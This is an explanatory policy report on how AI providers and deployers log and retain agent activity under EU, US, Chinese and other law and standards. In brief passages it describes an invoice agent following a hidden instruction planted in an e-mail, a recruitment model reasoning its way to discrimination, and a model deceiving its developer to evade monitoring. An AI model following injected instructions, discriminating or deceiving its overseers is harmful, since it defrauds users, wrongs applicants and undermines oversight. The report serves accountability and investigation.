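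Encryption with split keys keeps the full text but prevents any one party from reading it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 42. The software picks a random number, say 17, and gives the provider 42 + 17 = 59, the wholesaler 42 + 2 × 17 = 76, and an auditor 42 + 3 × 17 = 93. Any two of these shares are enough to recover the key. The provider and the wholesaler, for example, compute 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. Because recovering the key takes two shares, a thief must break into two organisations, and the provider cannot block an investigation by refusing to take part. The main drawback is that safety software cannot scan encrypted text, so the provider has to check for misuse before the text is encrypted.

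### A default period with extensions

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete activity logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. As an example, they cite Anthropic's retention period of 30 days, or up to two years for violations. They also suggest starting with a longer period when harm is more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, has access to accounts that can make purchases, or reads material about weapons.

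The default period works well for harm that people notice quickly. Users complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But the invoice fraud would be discovered two weeks after a 30-day log had been deleted, and other cases take even longer to discover. Anthropic found the incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in August 2026, but it had happened in January. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that the typical employee fraud lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it.

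A simple calculation shows how much the period matters. Suppose half of all harms come to light within 60 days, half of the rest within the next 60, and so on. The share that someone notices within *d* days is then

1 − 2^(−d/60)

That is 29% for 30 days, 47% for Google's 55 days, 88% for 180 days and 99% for a year. Real delays will not follow this curve exactly, and nobody has published good figures on them for AI agents. But unless most harms come to light within a few weeks, an extension will often come too late, because the logs will already have been deleted. For harm spread over many people, providers may have to rely entirely on complaints, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

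The longer period for risky uses would have saved the invoice log, because the provider can recognise a payment tool from the list of tools in the request. Harm from conversation alone is harder to predict. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over months of conversations with ChatGPT that they had found on his phone. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. ChatGPT saves chats until the user deletes them, so the conversations survived without anyone having classified them as risky. A provider could use software to look for signs of a crisis and keep those chats longer, but the label "possible suicide risk" is among the most sensitive data a company can hold about a person.

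Restricting access in stages as a record ages can ease this conflict. For the first 30 days, automated monitors could read the text. The provider could then encrypt it under split keys for the rest of a year, after which it would destroy the keys and keep only the text-free record of steps. A thief who broke into the provider alone would get 30 days of readable conversations, and the wholesaler could still have the trace opened on 17 April. Storage costs are not an obstacle because text takes up little space.

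An extension of the retention period also has to cover the logs of any earlier session whose notes the agent used. Customers need a quick way to request an extension, because a log can easily expire while a request waits three weeks in a support queue.

### For and against zero retention

The best argument for zero retention is that nobody can steal, leak or demand in court what a provider does not have. Lawyers and doctors also have duties of confidentiality that a supplier's good security does not remove. Anthropic heard from customers that each additional company holding their data meant new contracts, audits and notices to their own clients. Many of these businesses already keep thorough records, so a copy at the provider gives thieves a second target.

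The case against zero retention is partly about misuse. Fraudsters would choose a service that keeps no logs, and Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it found involved stolen passwords of legitimate business customers. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may be impossible without stored data, and suggest strict conditions for zero retention to reduce misuse. Such conditions do little against mistakes, however. A bank that passes every check can still have an agent that follows a hidden instruction in an e-mail, and the provider would then have no log to compare with the bank's.

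Customers could solve much of this problem by keeping the logs themselves, provided they cannot change them undetected. The provider could then keep none of the text, only the exact model version, the token counts and a hash of the input and output, with a random number added to prevent guessing. Google already keeps token counts and response times for OpenAI's models under zero retention. In April the wholesaler could supply its own copy of the invoice run, including the encrypted reasoning. The provider would check the copy against the hash and, if it still had the key, decrypt the reasoning.

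This arrangement fails if the customer keeps no logs either. Large banks have the staff and storage to keep them, but a wholesaler with 20 employees may use an invoicing app from a small software company that chose zero retention as a selling point. If the app doesn't keep its own log, the wholesaler will find out in April that the only records of the run are the e-mail and the bank transfer.

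## What European Union law and its draft standards require

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has detailed rules on logs, but nearly all of them apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are systems for certain sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, grading students or assessing who can repay a loan, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices or lifts. Paying a supplier's invoice falls into neither group, so if nobody has a log of the invoice run in April, the wholesaler probably cannot complain that failing to keep one broke EU law.

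The wholesaler could still become subject to the rules without buying new software, for example by having the invoice agent rank applicants for a warehouse job. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The wholesaler would then have to ensure that the agent can keep logs, and would have to retain technical documentation for ten years. The company that supplied the agent would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, for which a sentence in its terms of use might be enough.

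The Act has separate rules for companies that offer a finished system (system providers) and companies that offer a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT (model providers), though one company can be both.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

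Systems on the market before these dates remain exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the logging rules for years. The regulation does not settle whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. To argue that it does, an authority would first need a record of which models the tool had used.

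The duties may also shrink for regulated products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where a product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the system provider's duties on logging, documentation and access. The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission must add matching requirements on logs and serious incidents to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

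Lawmakers did not postpone Article 73, on reporting serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers did postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. An authority could argue that Article 73 still applies from August 2026, because lawmakers would have named it if they had wanted to delay it. A provider has the better argument, because the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act, and every system now on the market will count as existing in December 2027.

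### From the ability to log to a stored log

The logging rules are spread over several articles. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July regulation did not change the wording of the articles in this table.

| Article | Who | Duty | Period or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
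| 19 | System provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 18 | System provider | Keep the technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 21 | System provider | Give an authority access to the logs under its control | After a reasoned request |
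| 73 | System provider | Report serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring by the provider after the sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use. For a recruitment tool, this could mean recording every applicant's ranking, each change of model version and each case in which a recruiter overrode the ranking. The Act leaves these choices to the provider, which is why the paper on the interaction-trace gap recommends entries on authority and delegation.

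The AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a wanted list. The log must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border control and asylum authorities.

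Suppose a camera in a railway station checks 50,000 faces a day and wrongly reports a match for one in 10,000. The log must contain the five wrongly matched images but not the other 49,995. This protects travellers' privacy and lets an investigator check every false alarm, but it doesn't let the investigator find out why the system missed someone on the watchlist.

Article 12 leaves unclear whether logging must be switched on. A system with logging off by default still literally "technically allows" it, much as OpenTelemetry's conventions allow developers to record messages but leave them out by default. But a deployer cannot monitor a system through records that do not exist, and Articles 19 and 26 assume that the system generates logs automatically. The provider can settle the question in its instructions for use, which deployers must follow. The instructions must also describe, where relevant,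 how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Six months is a minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose, so a provider of credit-scoring software may need to keep logs for much longer. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

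The ten-year rule in Article 18 does not cover logs. In the eighth month after a rejection, an authority could therefore read how the provider designed and tested the recruitment tool, but might find nothing about how the tool ranked the rejected applicant. None of the articles in the table gives the applicant access to the log.

### No mention of tamper-proof logs

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not contain the words "tamper-proof", "immutable" or "integrity", and a plain text file that the provider can edit at any time could meet the wording of Article 12. According to many summaries, however, Article 12 requires tamper-proof logs, and sellers of logging software have an interest in that impression. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* describes the requirement more carefully, but presents its product's "immutable audit traces", with hash chains and signatures, as a way to meet the article.

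Article 15 comes closer to protecting logs from tampering, because it requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This could cover an intruder who changes a log to alter what the system does next. It is unlikely to cover an employee with administrator rights, and it certainly does not cover the provider itself.

Article 12 could be read more strictly, because it requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. A log that its owner can rewrite without anyone noticing provides little traceability for a system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act does not expressly require protections that would expose a forged log, but a provider that gives an authority incorrect information, such as a forged log, risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover.

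### Whether a reasoning trace is an event

Suppose a recruitment tool gives an applicant 61 points out of 100. In its reasoning trace, the model writes that two gaps of a year each in her CV are probably maternity leave and that it should rank her lower. A log of inputs and outputs would contain only the CV and the score. Whether the Act also requires the trace to be logged depends on the meaning of "events" in the Act.

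The argument for including the trace in the log is that the log is meant to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk. Discrimination is such a risk, and in this case the trace reveals it after one application, while the scores alone would reveal it only after many. The Act also requires providers to describe to deployers the information that helps explain an output, where the system can supply it.

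The argument against including the reasoning trace is that an "event" ordinarily means something that happens at a particular time, such as a search or a payment, not the text that led to it. Even for remote biometric identification, where the Act is most specific, the minimum list includes nothing about how the system arrived at a match. If lawmakers had wanted intermediate reasoning in every log, they would probably have required it there first. Traces also contain a lot of personal data and vary in their value as evidence.

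Practical guidance seems to focus more on recording inputs and outputs. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 and an annex of the AI Act into 488 questions for developers. One question under Article 12 asks which outputs or patterns the developers treat as signs of a risk. The suggested evidence includes automatic alerts, tools that monitor bias, and a mechanism that records inputs, outputs and metadata, but not a reasoning trace.

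The text supports neither a general duty to record traces nor a general exemption. Whether a provider must record them depends largely on the risks it has identified. If its tests show that the model sometimes guesses at pregnancies from gaps in a CV, and that these guesses appear in traces long before they show in the scores, the provider will find it hard to argue that the traces are irrelevant to identifying a risk. A provider whose model writes no trace for such decisions would need other evidence, such as results from rerunning the model with the gaps removed from the CV.

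### Calling another company's model

Many providers of recruitment software cannot record the trace because their product calls another company's model. As system providers, they still have the logging duty. The model provider has no duty under Article 12 or 19 for the recruitment tool, because it did not put that tool on the market.

The system provider can record everything its software sends and receives, including the CV, the prompt, the score, the tool calls and the model name in the response. Only the model provider can record the readable reasoning, any rerouting to another model, and the filters it applied on its servers.

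The Act gives system providers limited help. Punzi and colleagues say that model providers must write two sets of documentation. The detailed set, which covers design choices and training methods, goes only to authorities. System providers get a shorter set with general information about the model, its development and its training data, but model providers can withhold trade secrets from it. Neither set records individual runs of the model.

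The law leaves the remaining gap to contracts. Article 25(4) requires the system provider and its suppliers to specify in writing the information, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply. The July regulation added AI models to the supplies this covers and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source.

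A useful agreement for the recruitment tool would oblige the model provider to return the exact model version with every answer, keep the raw reasoning for at least six months, and decrypt it if an authority asks. Article 25(4) does not guarantee these terms. The parties have to specify what is "necessary" according to the state of the art, and they may disagree about whether that includes the reasoning. Punzi and colleagues point out that model providers have far more bargaining power than the companies that build on their models. A software company with ten employees will usually have to accept the provider's standard contract. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms, which small companies could at least cite in negotiations.

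### What "under their control" leaves out

Articles 19, 21 and 26 cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the Act does not define control.

Lawmakers can hardly have meant that a company controls only the logs on its own machines, because a company that rents all its storage from a cloud service would then control none. On that narrow reading, if recruitment software runs on an employer's servers and sends nothing back, the employer has to keep the log and the software company does not.

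A broader reading is that a company controls any log it has the right to keep, retrieve or delete, wherever it is stored. This makes more sense for cloud storage, but it gives system providers a reason not to seek the records that investigators would find most useful. If a provider negotiates a right to copies of the raw reasoning, it controls those copies and has to keep them for six months and show them to authorities, duties it can avoid by not asking for the copies.

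datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes retention as a duty that providers and deployers share, each for the logs it controls. On that view both must keep their copies if both have one. If the software sends every entry to the deployer's storage and keeps none, an authority has to turn to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that deployers must cooperate with authorities, but the express duty to open the logs is in Article 21, which covers only providers.

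Some model providers return encrypted copies of the reasoning, which are a borderline case. The recruitment company can store or delete these copies but cannot read them. Keeping them for the full six months is safest, since the model provider may still be able to decrypt them.

A system provider could try to use the control wording to avoid logging, for instance by choosing a model under zero data retention and storing nothing itself. This should fail, but only for events that the system itself can observe, because Article 12 separately requires the system to be able to record the relevant events. Once the model provider has deleted its own records, nobody can read the reasoning any more, yet neither company has broken a logging duty in the AI Act.

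### After a serious incident

A serious incident under the Act is one that causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination by a recruitment tool could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights law. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

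The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it may send an incomplete report first. Article 73 does not list what the report must contain. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance in September, after the legal deadline of 2 August. The report goes to the country where the incident occurred, which can be unclear for an online system. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of the draft, the deployer's business location counts if the exact place is unknown.

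Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The recruitment company must therefore inform them before it rewrites the system prompt in the running system to see whether the bias disappears, but it does not need their permission. It can rerun old applications on a separate copy before informing them, because that leaves the original unchanged.

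It is less clear whether the rule covers urgent repairs. Article 73 counts corrective action as part of the investigation the provider must carry out, which suggests that the rule covers repairs too. On a narrower reading, a repair is not an investigation, so a provider could replace a faulty model overnight and report it later. A provider can satisfy both readings by e-mailing the authority before the repair and archiving a copy of the old version. Neither step needs to delay the repair by more than a few minutes.

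The rule mentions the system but not its logs. Article 73 does not stop automatic deletion after an incident, so a provider that keeps logs for only six months could lose the relevant entries during the investigation. For some systems, the AI Office can now prevent this. The July regulation made it the only supervisor for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order these companies to retain all the data and documents it considers necessary to assess whether they comply. But the AI Office must first learn of the problem, and its order cannot preserve data that has already been deleted.

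### Models and their Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the July regulation did not postpone them. They apply whatever the model is used for, so they would cover the model behind the invoice agent. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also track, document and report serious incidents.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission and the member states' AI Board regard the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Providers that do not sign must show compliance by other means.

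The Code mostly concerns the model in general, not individual runs. Under its transparency chapter (ETO AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*), providers update their documentation for each new version of a model and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. Under its safety chapter (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, integration into systems, test results and safeguards for at least ten years. An authority could use these records to find out, for example, whether a model uses loops.

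The safety chapter mentions reasoning traces in its definition of a sound test. Among many possible signs of quality, the definition lists traces that represent a model's inner workings and that evaluators can read. The chapter does not ask providers to store the traces of ordinary users' requests.

After a serious incident, a signatory's first report has to cover seven points:

- the start and end dates;
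- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
- the provider's response;
- any recommendations to the authorities.

The provider may submit its root cause analysis later. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The provider also reports related patterns, such as near misses. It sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

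The deadlines largely match those of Article 73, but they run from a different moment.

| | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
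| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Deadline runs from | Learning of the incident | Learning that the model was involved |

The difference in the last row can be large. A model provider may read about a cyberattack in the news and discover weeks later, from its own logs, that the attacker used its model. The five days begin only with that discovery, which a provider with poor logs might never make.

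The Code requires providers to keep, for at least five years, documentation of the information they gather about an incident, but it sets no minimum period for the ordinary logs that information would come from. A provider that deleted the prompts before it learned of the incident can report that it lacks the inputs and outputs, because the Code requires it only to report what it knows and record what is missing. According to act legal, the Commission considers it essential that providers track relevant information continuously, because such information is easily lost or overwritten before they learn of an incident. That expectation would be much easier to enforce if it specified how many days providers must keep their logs.

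### Two unfinished standards

Two technical standards are meant to turn Article 12's requirements for high-risk systems into specifications that engineers can implement. Companies do not have to follow them, but if a company follows a European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, summarises its scope as common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. Earlier descriptions of the project also included a supporting information model, a common structure for log entries and the relations between them, but DIN's short summary of the 2026 version does not mention one. Without a common structure, the recruitment company and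 its model provider could both follow the standard and still produce logs that an investigator would have to match by hand.

The European standard prEN 18229-1 comes from a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Its draft for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), applies to any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The draft's list of events to log closely follows Article 12. It covers events that help analyse hazardous situations, indicate a substantial modification, or support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. A separate part deals with remote biometric identification.

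The draft also contains rules for deciding which events to log, and refers to a planned standard on risk management. This supports the view that a provider's own risk analysis determines what belongs in the log. Because providers must keep reassessing which events to log, a log from March and one from September may cover different events. Investigators will therefore need the dated lists of events to be logged as well as the logs.

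The draft has a clause on log protection, which could supply the safeguards against tampering that Article 12 lacks. However, the clause takes up less than a page and also covers privacy and the system's life cycle, which leaves little room for rules on who holds the keys or where a provider should deposit the root of a hash tree. The draft may leave those rules to ISO/IEC 24970.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one builds on it and adds an annex linking its clauses to the requirements of the AI Act. This arrangement follows a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN to avoid writing the same standard twice. An engineer would therefore need both documents, but only the European one is designed to create the legal presumption.

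The two drafts are at different stages. National standards bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. By June it had reached the final draft stage, after which normally only editorial changes are possible. DIN's page still lists the German version as a project. The European draft entered its public enquiry in May 2026 and could still change considerably. It also relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and the standards on risk management and quality management, all three of which were still drafts at that point. A company that wants to design its logging system around the finished standards may have little time left before 2 December 2027.

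## Logging duties in the United States, China and South Korea

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Article 12, but companies there have had a new reason to keep logs since 3 December 2026. On that day, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors in a memorandum to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did and of its people's instructions, decisions, warnings and actions. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice to examine. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

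The memo uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term on 29 September, and the Justice Department passed the order on to its staff a week later (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The term would also cover simpler systems such as the invoice agent, and might cover a spam filter, because a footnote ties it to an older legal definition that includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people.

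### Why a memo without duties matters

The DOJ memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular "recordkeeping procedure" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It also does not make unexpected AI behaviour a crime. Prosecutors must still show that responsible people had the state of mind the offence requires, such as knowledge or wilful blindness.

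The new memo may change behaviour anyway, because it affects how prosecutors treat a company under investigation. Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2020), prosecutors consider how well a company's compliance programme works when they decide whether to bring charges and when they negotiate a plea. The memo supplements later versions of that document. Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* refers to the "talismanic significance" of such guidance. The department has also used the guidance before to influence what companies store. In 2023 it told prosecutors to consider companies' policies on keeping communications data, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Insights from Updated DOJ Guidance*. One concern then was messaging apps that delete messages automatically, and zero data retention raises much the same problem.

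Suppose an AI agent at an American chain of clinics bills Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, for 400 treatments that never took place. The agent's instructions would help show whether a manager told it to find more treatments to bill or it mistook cancelled appointments for completed ones. If the chain used zero data retention and kept no log of its own, prosecutors could not treat the gap as proof of fraud, but they could judge the compliance programme weak. If the chain kept its own copies of the prompts and tool calls, it could easily defend using zero data retention. The memo also mentions civil lawsuits under the False Claims Act, in which the government only has to prove reckless disregard of the truth, not intent to defraud.

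A complete log can incriminate a company as well as clear it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, but a company that never creates them usually breaks no law. A company with something to hide has therefore had good reason to log as little as possible. The memo gives it a reason to log more, because prosecutors may credit a compliance programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem early and reported it. How much a missing log will hurt a company won't be clear until prosecutors have applied the memo in real cases.

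Two of the memo's sample questions for prosecutors go beyond the company's own files: whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. This gives deployers a reason to negotiate with their model provider before anything goes wrong. It is debatable whether the reasoning trace is part of a reliable account of what the system did. A deployer can hardly be blamed for not producing text it cannot read, but a prosecutor could ask why the deployer discarded the encrypted copy.

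Robinson notes that nobody knows yet how prosecutors will treat companies that delete data to comply with privacy laws. California made this question more pressing in September with a new law, SB 923. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law lets people demand that a business delete data it has collected about them from other sources, as well as data they supplied themselves. A Californian bookkeeper whose e-mails an invoice agent has read could therefore ask a company covered by the law to erase them from its log. Companies may refuse if another law requires them to keep the data, but the memo expressly creates no such requirement, so they would have to rely on another exception, such as the one for security.

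### California and New York

California and New York regulate the developers of the most capable models, but neither state's law requires them to keep a general log of what those models generate.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer redacts part of a document it must publish, for example to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted information for five years, the only retention period the law expressly sets.

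Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it does not have to include any logs.

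One type of reportable incident would be very hard to recognise without logs: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The model's actions may look normal while its reasoning trace describes the deception. The 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so poor logs can delay or prevent a report, as they can under the EU's Code of Practice.

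The duty to follow the published framework could indirectly require developers to keep logs. The framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. A large developer that promises in its framework to record all its internal agents and review their traces must do so, and may not make materially false statements about it. The law does not say how much a developer must promise, so a cautious legal department will prefer vague wording.

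New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 amendment brought the law closer to California's but kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* states that the 72 hours begin when a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore cannot wait until it is certain, which California's wording might allow. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter.

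The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on records. It would have required developers to keep details of their safety tests for as long as the model was in service plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended law, which follows California's model, appears to have dropped this requirement. It also omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

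Regulators could still add logging rules. New York's law gives rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The state also enacted two laws that year, AB 1405 on auditing AI and SB 813 on independent organisations that verify it. Auditors need records to examine, so their standards may determine which ones companies keep.

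### Job applicants and brokers

California's employment discrimination regulations cover more of the generation logs than SB 53 does. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for at least four years. The term includes any data used in or resulting from the operation of such a system.

The recruitment tool that guessed at an applicant's maternity leave would fall under these rules if a Californian employer used it. The CV and the score clearly count as such data. The regulations don't mention reasoning traces, but a trace results from using the system just as the score does, so the argument for including it is stronger than under the EU's AI Act, where the answer depends on whether a trace counts as an "event". But here too, the employer may never receive a readable trace.

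US securities firms have had to keep records of their business for decades. Neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, has set retention rules specifically for AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The article reports on a panel organised by a seller of compliance technology, which has an interest in firms worrying about compliance, but the panel's main point, that the existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work, is sound.

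The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, and some other records for six. If an AI system drafts an e-mail recommending a share to a client, the sent e-mail is clearly a record. It is less clear whether the prompt and the rejected drafts are records too. A prompt asking the system to tidy up a sentence hardly looks like a business communication, but one that sets out the client's finances and asks for a recommendation looks much more like one.

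FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms consider storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version they used and when. It also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make its results hard to trace. A firm that ignores the suggestions has not automatically broken a rule, but an examiner may ask why it ignored them. A broker cannot rely on a 30-day archive, such as OpenAI's compliance logs, for records it must keep for three years.

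Rule 17a-4 specifies how brokers must protect electronic records, while the EU's Article 12 has no such requirement for logs. Brokers can use write-once storage or a system with a complete audit trail that lets them recreate the original after any change or deletion. The SEC added the second option in 2022. If a broker's AI records count as records under the rule, they have stronger legal protection against undetected editing than a European recruitment tool's logs will have.

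### Prompts as federal records

The US government's own use of AI falls under the Federal Records Act. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that whether AI material is a federal record depends on what an agency does with it, so using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. Relevant factors include whether officials relied on the material for a decision, shared it with others, or put it into an agency system.

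Prompts are probably records if an agency saves them in its own system and officials either circulate them or use them for official purposes beyond personal convenience. AI outputs are probably records if the agency saves them and uses them for official business. An audit trail, a log of a user's queries and results, becomes a record if the agency captures it and uses it for something like an investigation. If an official turns on the audit trail only as a memory aid, it is probably a personal file that the official can delete. The lists of likely records do not mention reasoning traces, but a trace that an agency saved and relied on would arguably qualify as an output.

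Suppose a federal official asks a chatbot to assess an application for disability benefits and edits its draft refusal into a letter. The letter is a record, but the prompt may not be. It may exist only in the official's chatbot account, and under the guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains. Even if the prompt is a record, the agency may be able to class it as "intermediary" and destroy it once the letter exists. An applicant who suspects that the official told the chatbot to look for reasons to refuse might then find only the letter.

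Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". The benefits case shows why this is a serious problem, since whether the public can later examine a prompt may depend on where an official happened to save it.

In the guidance's defence, the law has long exempted rough notes that nobody circulates or relies on, and officials would probably think less freely if every half-formed question were archived. But the Act also requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, so an agency that lets a chatbot assess applications may have to create a record even if nobody chose to save one. Under the guidance, an agency that uses AI to search its files for a freedom of information request may have to keep the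 prompts in the case file to show how it searched. It would be sensible to treat prompts that affect a person's benefits the same way.

### China

China has no single AI law, so its logging duties come from general internet law and several sets of rules for AI services. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term broad enough to cover almost any online service, to keep network logs for at least six months. A 2018 regulation on security assessments for services that can influence public opinion suggests what the authorities expect in such logs: the user's account, the time and type of each operation and the network addresses, as well as records of what users publish.

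A log with only these fields would show that the wholesaler's agent sent three requests on the morning of 3 March, but not the hidden line in the e-mail. Such a log, combined with China's rules on verifying users' identities, is more useful for finding out who used a service than for explaining what a model did.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, both limit and require record-keeping. Providers must not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs and usage records that could identify a user. If they discover someone using the service for illegal activities, they must act against that user, keep the relevant records and report the matter. The measures set no separate retention period for these records. During an inspection, providers must explain their training data and algorithms and give the authorities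 the technical and data support they need. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company's internal invoice agent would normally be exempt.

China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, contain the clearest retention duty specific to AI. Providers must put a visible label on generated content in many cases, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. A provider may supply a version without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a log of this, including who received the content, for at least six months.

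An investigator could use the content number to trace a forged invoice or a fake photograph to the run that produced it, but only if the provider stores the same number with the prompt and the model version. The labelling rules do not expressly require providers to do so.

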